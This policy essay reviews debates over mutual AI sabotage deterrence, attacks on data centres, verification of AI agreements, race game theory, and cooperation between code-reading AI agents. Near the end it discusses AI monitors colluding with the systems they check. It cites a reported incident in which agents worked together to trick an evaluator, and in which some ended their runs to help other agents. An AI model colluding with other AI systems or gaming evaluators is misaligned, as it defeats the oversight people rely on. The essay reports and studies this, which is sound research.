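In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work well enough to deter anyone. They point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, usually has an obvious author, and would almost certainly bring a devastating reply. None of this is assured when a state sabotages an AI project. The victim could also rebuild a data centre, move its training elsewhere, spread the work over many sites or go underground.

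The limited evidence on how well sabotage works comes from cyberattacks and war games. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. He has also taken part in exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both projects, but he has not seen it stop one in any game. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

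Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than this suggests. Frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply chains for the best chips are also easy to disrupt. A government could harden all of this, but that would take time and money it needed for research, and its rivals would see the hardening as evidence of its intentions.

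A delay might be enough for a close competitor. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. Sabotage that delayed the Americans by six months would have erased that lead, even without permanent damage. But a delay would help a country such as Russia much less, because it has no competitive project of its own and would still fall behind. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that such a country might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. If the danger is loss of control, a six-month delay helps only if researchers use the time to make the system safer.

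Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND raised a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that stops its own AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Stopping makes that loss certain, while racing leads to it only if the sabotage works, so a leader might as well race. The nuclear standoff gives leaders a much clearer choice, because a country stands to lose its cities if it attacks and keeps them if it stays at peace.

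Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing has other drawbacks. The country would have to pay for hardening, and would face harsher responses as it continued. It could also develop AI in a slower, less alarming way. This last point is the best part of the reply, because it means the country could hold back without giving up AI altogether. The threat of harsher responses is more troubling, since it means attacking things other than the AI project. Abecassis expects MAIM would have to rely on this kind of punishment, and thinks it would be far more likely to get out of control.

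A government that sabotages a rival's AI project also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They describe an alternative in which the United States would harden its AI projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be if the rivals had no clear understandings with each other.

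### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Data centres in the Gulf came under attack in March 2026, after the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February and Iran responded against targets in the region. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, reported for the Associated Press that drones had "directly struck" two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) gave the same account and reported Amazon's warning that recovery would take a long time. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, these may have been the first attacks on data centres in any war.

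Amazon runs its cloud service from many sites so that others can take over when one fails, and Chan at first described the disruption as local and limited. But in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three Emirati zones, each of which is a separate group of data centres. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, added that Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline. Arab News also reported in *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) that the affected sites were still out of service.

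The strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja on one point, the vulnerability of data centres. Data centres are large and hard to hide, their guards and fences are meant to stop intruders rather than drones, and a few drones can put one out of action for more than six months.

The attacks on Amazon's data centres are much weaker evidence that such attacks would hold back a superpower's AI. Many of the customers were banks, payment companies and delivery services, which could move to data centres in other countries. Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A company with only one large training site would find it harder to carry on after losing it, but it could learn from Amazon and spread its work over several sites beforehand.

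The strikes also provide little evidence about escalation, because Iran was already at war with the United States and hit American property in third countries. Attacking a data centre in Texas during peacetime would be a very different decision for China.

The reaction in the Gulf is a bad sign for an agreement against fortification. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the Emirates were considering underground data centres by September. A government that buries its data centres to protect them from Iran also protects them from everyone else. China or the United States could give the same innocent reason for hardening an AI project. McNamara's thin missile shield against China raised the same problem in 1967.

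### Who else would get in?

Weak security creates risks even if no government ever sabotages anything. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. A flaw that lets Chinese intelligence copy a model's weights may also let a criminal gang copy them.

Supporters of MAIM do not want AI projects left open to everyone. The level 5 that Delaney mentions is the top of a security scale published by RAND. In principle, a company could choose a lower level that keeps out terrorists and ordinary criminals but not a superpower.

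It may be hard for a company to maintain security that stops criminals but not a superpower's intelligence agency. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that AI systems skilled at hacking could spread widely. If such a system lets a criminal do what only an intelligence agency could do before, the company has to choose between keeping everyone out and letting many people in. Theft by a superpower can also lead to further theft. Once China had a copy of an American model, terrorists could try to steal it from either country, and American security would no longer be enough to stop them.

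### Could inspection replace exposure?

A government that invites inspectors knows who enters and can still keep everyone else out. It could protect its model weights as strongly as possible while letting a rival check how much computing it does and for what purpose. Governments used satellites to check compliance with the ABM Treaty, but a satellite cannot show what a data centre is computing. Researchers have therefore recently studied other ways for states to check compliance with an AI agreement.

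Rival states would have to find each other's AI data centres before they could inspect or sabotage them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites evidence that outsiders can detect a site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. This figure comes from a single analysis, which does not establish how small a site would have to be to escape notice or how well a government could hide one.

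Inspectors would then need to know what a declared data centre was doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one method. The inspecting side records the time and a hash of all the data going in and out. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. Later the host has to show that the work it declared matches the recorded hashes. If it does, the inspectors can conclude that the data centre was not secretly doing other work. They don't have to collect the host's secrets while recording. As the title suggests, the method also doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. Trust would be a problem for the kind of AI inspector that Hendrycks and colleagues imagined, because each government would suspect the other of tampering with it.

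This method checks whether the host is telling the truth about its work, but not whether the work is safe. Nuclear inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 could tell one type of missile from another by measuring the neutrons each gave off, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains. Nobody can yet show everyone that an AI model is harmless by taking a similar measurement. Methods for studying the inside of a model are improving, but experts still disagree about what the results prove.

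Limits on research are harder to check than limits on data centres, since a better algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads or on a laptop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to verify such limits and warns that publishing these methods could also help people evade the limits.

Even perfect inspection would not settle how to respond to a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* does not address that question, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Under the ABM Treaty, a government had time to complain about a violation before building more weapons, as in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

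With AI, the time a government would have to respond to a violation depends on what the agreement limits. If it limits chips or data centres, a violator has to buy or build them, which would probably take months or years. The rival could use that time to protest, impose sanctions or restart its own project, and might never need sabotage. If the agreement allows huge data centres but forbids autonomous research inside them, a violator only has to change the software. An inspector might discover this within a day, but the rival would then need a quick way to stop it, such as sabotage or an off-switch. Inspection can therefore replace exposure to sabotage much more easily under the early limits that Abecassis prefers than under the late ones in the original proposal.

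Governments would also want a way to leave any agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states' views of AI will probably change faster than their views on other subjects, and that a state with no acceptable way to leave an agreement is more likely to break it. The ABM Treaty allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. The same notice period would be riskier for AI, because a country that had already built its data centres might finish a dangerous project before the notice ran out or soon afterwards.

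### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

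On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

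The incident channel could reduce one danger that Arnold described. If American analysts saw something alarming in a Chinese data centre, officials could ask China about it before anyone acted. But Chinese officials might lie, and none of the measures announced so far would let the Americans check their answers.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for outside evaluators to work inside all the leading AI companies, and for coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Ferguson (2026) recounts these proposals with some scorn in *AIpocalypse Now*. The evaluators would report on companies in their own country, so they would not give a foreign government the access that MAIM requires. But their findings could give the two governments something more useful to exchange than assurances.

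Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to leave its AI projects open to sabotage. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. Under MAIM, he would have to leave the projects behind that lead open to Chinese sabotage.

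## Is an exposed AI project more like an exposed city or an exposed missile?

The reasoning behind the ABM Treaty was that a government is less likely to start a war if its cities are exposed, but that exposed missiles give its rival a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to leave AI projects exposed, so the case for MAIM is much stronger if an AI project is more like a city than a missile.

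Like a city, an exposed AI project is valuable to its owner, so the threat of losing it might make the owner cautious. But like an exposed missile, it also gives rivals a reason to destroy it while they can, because it may produce the means to dominate everyone else.

| | What is exposed | What is protected | When the harm falls | What the harm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence under the treaty | Cities | Submarines and hardened silos | After an attack | Punishes the attacker |
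| First strike on vulnerable missiles | Missiles and bombers | The attacker's own forces | Before the missiles are fired | Prevents retaliation |
| MAIM | Data centres and the networks they depend on | Nuclear forces and the means of sabotage | Before the project succeeds | Prevents dominance |

In the last two columns, MAIM looks more like a first strike than like deterrence under the treaty. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He argues that the superpowers avoided war because neither could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would keep both permanently ready to strike.

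He is right about the timing. But an attack on a data centre, unlike a first strike on missiles, leaves the victim's means of retaliation intact.

### How large a prize would justify striking first?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts the nuclear case into one formula. The attacker loses I by launching a first strike, which has a chance p of disarming the rival. If the strike works, the attacker gains V. If it fails, the rival retaliates and the attacker loses a further D. Peace is valued at zero, so striking first is better than peace only if V is greater than (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

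Suppose I is 1 and D is 100, in arbitrary units. If the strike has a 10 percent chance of disarming the rival, the prize must be worth more than 910 to justify it. At 50 percent the prize must be worth more than 102, and at 90 percent more than about 12. A first strike is therefore more attractive when retaliation would be less destructive or is easier to avoid. A shield over cities has much the same effect as raising p, while moving missiles to submarines lowers p.

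### Why the fear of disaster might not slow an AI race

Tan mainly studies the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. In Tan's model of this race, the size of the possible disaster does not affect when countries deploy.

There are two countries, and whichever deploys AGI first is the leader. With probability π the AGI is safe. The leader then gets most of its value V, and the follower gets a share S. Otherwise the AGI causes a catastrophe that costs each country D, whichever of them built it. The payoffs are:

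- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country deploys if it would rather lead than follow. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the country deploys once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose the winner takes everything, I is 1, and the AGI has an even chance of being safe. A country then deploys once the prize is worth more than 2, whether D is 100 or a million. But with D at 100, the leader comes out ahead on average only if the prize is worth more than 102. If the prize is worth between 2 and 102, each country expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

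The pressure is even greater if a country trusts its own AGI more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own would have a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent. With D at 100, it would rather deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing, because it believes it is preventing a more dangerous launch. Tan sees this reasoning in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified their companies' part in the race.

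The result depends heavily on what a country expects to happen if it waits. In the nuclear formula it stays at peace, whereas in the AI model its rival deploys immediately, at the same risk. If the rival would wait too, the expected catastrophe no longer cancels, and the threshold in the winner-takes-all case has the same formula as the nuclear threshold. Tan is therefore comparing a calm nuclear standoff with the last moments of an AI race. A nuclear crisis in which each government expected the other to fire would be much more like the AI race.

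Most real situations would fall somewhere between these extremes. The model can be extended by letting r be the chance that the rival deploys if a country waits. With the same numbers as before, the country deploys first if the prize is worth more than:

| Chance that the rival deploys | Prize needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 102 |
| 50 percent | 52 |
| 90 percent | 12 |
| 100 percent | 2 |

So the fear of catastrophe still restrains a country unless it is sure that its rival will go ahead. However, Tan's model may understate the temptation to race. It gives a country whose rival builds a safe AGI first a payoff of zero, the same as peace, although Tan describes losing the race as the end of that country's sovereignty. If the payoff for losing were -50 instead, the figure in the second row would fall from 52 to 27.

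### What other models of the race assume

Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) looks at the earlier decision of whether to race. By Tan's account, it finds that two countries can keep to safe development if the harm from a misaligned AGI (one with goals its makers did not intend) outweighs the advantage of being first.

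In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also question whether the rival is bound to race. They set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. It therefore does better by racing whatever the rival does, even though both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

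Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these scores leave out much of the danger. Racing makes preventive war and loss of control more likely, and the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. Suppose these dangers take 1.5 points off a country's score whenever it races. Racing alone then scores 2.5, which is worse than the 3 for mutual restraint. Racing against a racing rival scores 0.5, which is better than the 0 for holding back while the rival races. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and point out that a country can influence what its opponent does.

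*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed model, in which each country either pauses or races towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C. In a simplified version, suppose that a country always wins the race if an equal rival has paused, and that if both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later. Racing against a paused rival is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C and pausing is worth 0.5, so racing is better only if C is less than about 2.3. Anyone who thinks losing control of superintelligence would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good should prefer to pause.

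In the full model, the answer also depends on how far one country is ahead of the other. Each is most tempted to cut corners and sprint when they are nearly level, but a country that is well ahead may choose to pause while the other races to catch up. This is a problem for MAIM, because theft and sabotage would tend to bring the rivals level. One argument for letting China steal American model weights was that a smaller gap would give it less reason to attack, but in this model a smaller gap also makes a pause harder to keep.

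*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage in its model of the race between the United States and China. In the model's dominant equilibrium, the two countries sabotage each other, whereas MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will make actual sabotage rare. Later versions of the model add pre-emptive strikes.

The payoffs in all these models are assumptions, and nobody has a good way to measure them. The models are most useful for showing which beliefs matter, above all what each government thinks its rival will do if it holds back.

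### The hardening window

A government needs time to bury a large data centre. A rival that notices the digging can still attack until the site is secure, but knows that it soon won't be able to. Hendrycks and colleagues note that rivals could sabotage a fortified site during construction, and that even rumours of fortification might alarm them.

Suppose the United States starts moving its largest AI project underground. China thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the project will become a bid for dominance, which would cost China 100. An attack would cost China 20, mainly through American retaliation. It has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project above ground, but only a 10 percent chance once the project is underground. China's expected losses are:

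| | Attack now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Project stays above ground | 26 | 12 |
| Project is about to move underground | 26 | 30 |

If the project stays exposed, China can wait and attack only if the project becomes dangerous. There is a 30 percent chance of that, in which case China would lose 20 by attacking and still face a one-in-five chance of losing 100, so waiting has an expected loss of 12. Once the project is underground, an attack would lose China more than it saved, so waiting means a 30 percent chance of losing 100, or an expected loss of 30. Attacking before the move would lose China 20, plus another 100 in the 6 percent chance that the project survives and becomes dangerous, for an expected loss of 26. Hardening therefore gives China a reason to attack immediately when it would otherwise have waited.

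This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' case against fortification, but only if China can detect a bid for dominance in time. If it expected to detect fewer than about 22 percent of bids in time, it would do better to attack at once, even if the project stayed above ground. If China put the chance of a bid below 25 percent, it would do better to wait even while the site was going underground, so governments could harden AI projects more safely while those projects still looked fairly harmless.

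A missile shield creates a similar window because it may take years to build. Yet neither superpower attacked the other's interceptor sites during construction. Such an attack could have started a nuclear war, and adding warheads or decoys was a much safer response. A rival facing a half-buried data centre might also have safer responses, such as recruiting someone who works there, hiding malicious software in equipment bound for the site or speeding up its own project. But it could not rely on them as much as Soviet planners could rely on more missiles.

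Inspection may make the end of a race more dangerous. Tan expects reliable monitoring to reduce the pressure early on, because a country that knows its rival is years behind can put safety first. Near the end, a lagging country could learn from monitoring that it is about to lose, and it might rush out an unsafe AGI. Tan proposes promising the loser part of the prize. With the earlier numbers, that share would have to be about 49.5 percent to stop countries deploying too early. But a government that could believe such a promise would probably have had little reason to race.

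### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND asked whether AGI would make war more likely. They listed the factors that push governments towards preventive attack and applied them to three scenarios. They concluded that war was unlikely, but that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

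MAIM is mainly meant to prevent a monopoly. A country that already had AGI would know what AGI could do, and might be able to use it to blunt retaliation if it attacked a rival's AI project. The attack would also be easier if the rival had agreed to leave that project exposed. Exposure would then help the first country to build AGI keep its monopoly. The United States, however, had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet bomb project to keep it.

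Much depends on what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI drew a dilemma from the RAND report: telling policymakers how much powerful AI could change the world seems plainly right, but leaders who believe it may be more willing to start a war over AI.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project. And it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be especially likely to take that risk if its rival's AI systems were visibly and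 rapidly improving themselves. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into a war more easily during an AI race.

These reasons suggest that the risk is low now and could rise quickly. Many of today's leaders don't expect superintelligence soon enough to fight over it, and Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race for it. But the inspections and intelligence that MAIM needs would also show a government when it had the most reason to attack.

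### Is sabotage really like a first strike?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM's threat of sabotage is self-defence that preserves some balance of power, and that the aggressive act is the bid for total dominance. A country that expects its rivals to stop it has less reason to try. In Tan's model, a penalty that falls only on the country that races reduces its incentive to race. Tan recommends creating such a penalty by having developers put up a large sum, which they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. Sabotage would also penalise only the racing country.

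However, the saboteur probably has an AI project too. If China destroyed the leading American project and kept its own, it would gain an advantage rather than just preserve a balance. To prevent this, the United States would need ways to sabotage Chinese projects that could survive a Chinese attack, much as a nuclear power needs missiles that can survive a first strike. It would also need to be confident that they still worked, which is difficult with cyberweapons because a rival may already have found and disabled them. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns that the result would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

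Nuclear weapons might keep such a contest within limits. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as an addition to nuclear deterrence. Delaney thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome that deterrence. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), similarly expects countermeasures to keep nuclear forces safe from an AI-assisted first strike. If they are right, a country that attacked an AI project would still have to fear retaliation. But a country that lost the race would also keep its nuclear deterrent, so it would have less need to attack, and MAIM would be less necessary.

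Tan's nuclear formula can be adapted to an attack on an AI project. In the original, the attacker suffers retaliation only if the attack fails, because success disarms the rival. A successful attack on a data centre does not disarm the rival, so the attacker may suffer retaliation either way. The attack is then justified only if the prize is worth more than (I + D)/p. The table shows this minimum for each attack, with I kept at 1.

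| Chance that the attack works | Attack on missiles, D = 100 | Attack on an AI project, D = 100 | Attack on an AI project, D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 910 | 1,010 | 60 |
| 50 percent | 102 | 202 | 12 |
| 90 percent | 12 | 112 | 7 |

If retaliation would be severe, an exposed AI project is much safer than an exposed missile. Even with a 90 percent chance of success, attacking the project is worthwhile only if the prize is at least 112, compared with 12 for attacking missiles. This advantage could shrink as governments let AI run their cyber defences and weapons, because disabling the AI would then also weaken the victim's ability to retaliate.

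But the victim may not retaliate severely. It can rebuild a data centre, and an attack on a remote site could kill few people. This is an advantage over nuclear deterrence, because both countries could survive a mistaken act of sabotage, while a mistaken nuclear attack could kill millions. But it also makes it hard to believe that a government would answer sabotage with a nuclear strike. If the likely retaliation does only 5 units of damage, the prize needed at 90 percent falls to 7. So if its owner could tolerate losing it, an AI project is a more tempting target than a city, and threatening it is a weaker deterrent.

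### Protecting AI projects instead

Mazarr's alternative treats an AI project more like a retaliatory missile, which its owner should protect. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely and try not to fall far behind. They would also hide, disperse and harden their AI infrastructure, and make their societies more resilient to AI-enabled attacks. Each would keep enough ways to retaliate that an attacker could not expect to escape retaliation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience for the United States, and defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. This strategy also draws on what stabilised the Cold War, and is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

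Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so that no single advance would give one country control over the other. In that case, China would have little reason to attack while hardening was under way. If one country could pull far ahead within a few months, the promises would be worth much less, and hardening could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

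Protection also does nothing to reassure a government that mainly fears its rival will lose control of its own AI. Two countries with hardened silos can each be fairly confident that the other's missiles will stay where they are. But if an AI system in a hardened data centre escaped its operators' control, a foreign government would have far fewer ways to stop it.

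## Would AI agents cooperate better if they could read one another's code?

A government can inspect a rival's missile bases, and perhaps its data centres, but it cannot read the minds of the rival's leaders. AI agents, meaning programs that act for a person or company, might be able to do something close to that by reading one another's code. If two firms' agents could do this before making a deal, each could check what the other was going to do, but each could also search the other's code for weaknesses.

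Researchers usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In this table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating. Two countries deciding whether to race to AGI face the same problem. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because each player still gains by breaking the promise.

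### Cooperating only with a copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a version in which each player gives a program to a shared computer, and the programs can read each other's text before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) traces this program back to work from 1984.

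This program's weakness is that it compares text and ignores behaviour. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that even adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect, though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Agents from different developers would almost never have identical code.

### Proving that the other will cooperate

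*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes agents that look for mathematical proofs about each other's behaviour. One such agent cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its decision no longer depends on the comments or variable names in the opponent's code. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, the agent never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

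When two of these agents meet, the outcome is less obvious, because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that they cooperate. It says that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be "both agents cooperate". If a proof of S existed, both agents would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S, and both agents will find the proof. Critch extended the result to agents that can search only proofs up to a certain length, as any real computer must.

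A more trusting agent does surprisingly badly. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) examined an agent that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect on each other, because by Löb's theorem each can prove that the other will defect. Against the stricter agent, it cooperates and gets 0, while the stricter agent defects and gets 5. This second result follows from symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, so the two must make opposite choices. The stricter agent never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

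All this works for short programs written for the purpose, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

### Simulating the other

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that runs the other program instead of proving things about it. With a small probability e, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

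Two such programs would simulate each other forever if they never cooperated outright. Suppose players A and B both submit the program with e = 0.05. A's program cooperates outright 5 percent of the time. Otherwise it runs B's program, which either cooperates outright or runs A's program again. Eventually one run cooperates outright and every earlier run copies that move, so both players always get 3. The chance that the chain of runs lasts longer than n runs is 0.95 to the power n, so the average length is 1/e, or 20 runs, and fewer than 5 percent of chains exceed 60.

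Oesterheld's program cooperates 5 percent of the time against a program that always defects. It averages 0.95 and the defector averages 1.2, far less than the 3 the defector's owner could have had by cooperating. Lowering e from 0.05 to 0.01 would reduce the defector's average to 1.04, but the chains would average 100 runs. With these payoffs, no program can average more than 3 against Oesterheld's if e is at most one third.

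The method works even on programs that nobody can interpret, since it only has to run them. With three players, though, each simulation would start nearly two more simulations on average, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues fixed this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine when the simulations stop.

Agents of different designs can also cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that a program that simulates its partner can form a cooperative equilibrium with one that tries to prove what its partner will do. But a forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, notes that any agent with a limited computing budget may exhaust it before recognising a cooperative partner.

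### What openness does not fix

Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, even when each can read the other, because cooperating with an unconditional defector lowers your payoff from 1 to 0. Openness can also sustain very unequal deals. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what the others could hold that player down to, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose B's program cooperates 40 percent of the time if A's program always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. If A accepts this deal, B averages 4.2 and A averages 1.2, which is still better for A than the payoff of at most 1 it would get by refusing.

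A readable agent can also lose to one that commits first. Suppose two agents must divide $10 and get nothing if they disagree. A's code shows that A will accept any positive amount. B's owner reads this and submits a program that demands $9 and cannot back down, so A takes $1. If A's code had been secret, B's owner would have had to guess how much to demand. If both owners rush to submit programs that demand $9, neither gets anything.

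Cooperation between agents can be bad for everyone else, as it is for the police in the prisoner's dilemma. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if the two can read each other well enough to cooperate, they may collude against the people relying on the check. Their paper cites reports of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for other agents.

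### How much does an agent need to show?

An agent can often build trust without showing everything to everyone. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other. In an invented example, A can walk away, which gives both players 0, or trust B. If B cooperates, both get 2. If B cheats, A loses 4 and B gets 5. B would cheat if trusted, so A walks away.

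Now suppose A can simulate B to see what it will do, which lowers A's payoff by 0.1. In one equilibrium, A simulates 60 percent of the time and otherwise trusts B without checking, while B cheats 2.5 percent of the time. Simulating saves A an average of 0.1, which exactly offsets the reduction, and B averages 2 whether it cheats or not. A averages 1.85, so both are much better off than if A had walked away. If simulating lowered A's payoff by half as much, B would cheat half as often.

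This works because A's lack of trust was the only obstacle. Kovarik and colleagues also found games in which simulation leaves both players worse off. This could happen, for example, if A could use a simulation to discover the lowest price B would accept. Because A can't credibly promise not to run the simulation, B may refuse to negotiate, and both lose a deal they would have liked.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, offer a way around this kind of problem. Their programs can withhold private information unless the other program is committed to using it acceptably. For example, a seller's agent might have a file that proves it has another offer but also shows its deadline. It could open the file only to a buyer's agent whose code rules out exploiting the deadline. They show that conditional disclosure can achieve full cooperation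 in some cases where simply publishing the information cannot.

Duclaux and colleagues tested partial disclosure with eight simple programs, each of which received an imperfect signal about which program it was facing. They measured transparency as the share of this uncertainty that the signal removed. When programs had to be 80 percent confident before cooperating, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. The threshold was 0.14 or lower when programs needed only 50 percent confidence, and cooperation required full transparency when they needed certainty.

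Those thresholds depend on the eight programs, but Duclaux and colleagues also proved more generally that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other sees, the stable outcomes are the same as with no disclosure. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. A disclosure of any size is therefore useless unless it ties down the agent's behaviour, and a small one that does so can be enough.

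### Experiments with language models

In a 2013 tournament, programs received each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. The top three ignored the code and played randomly, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026). Language models are much better at reading strategies. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested 12 models on the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, asking whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and strategy names, and 84 percent after they replaced every name in the code with a random string.

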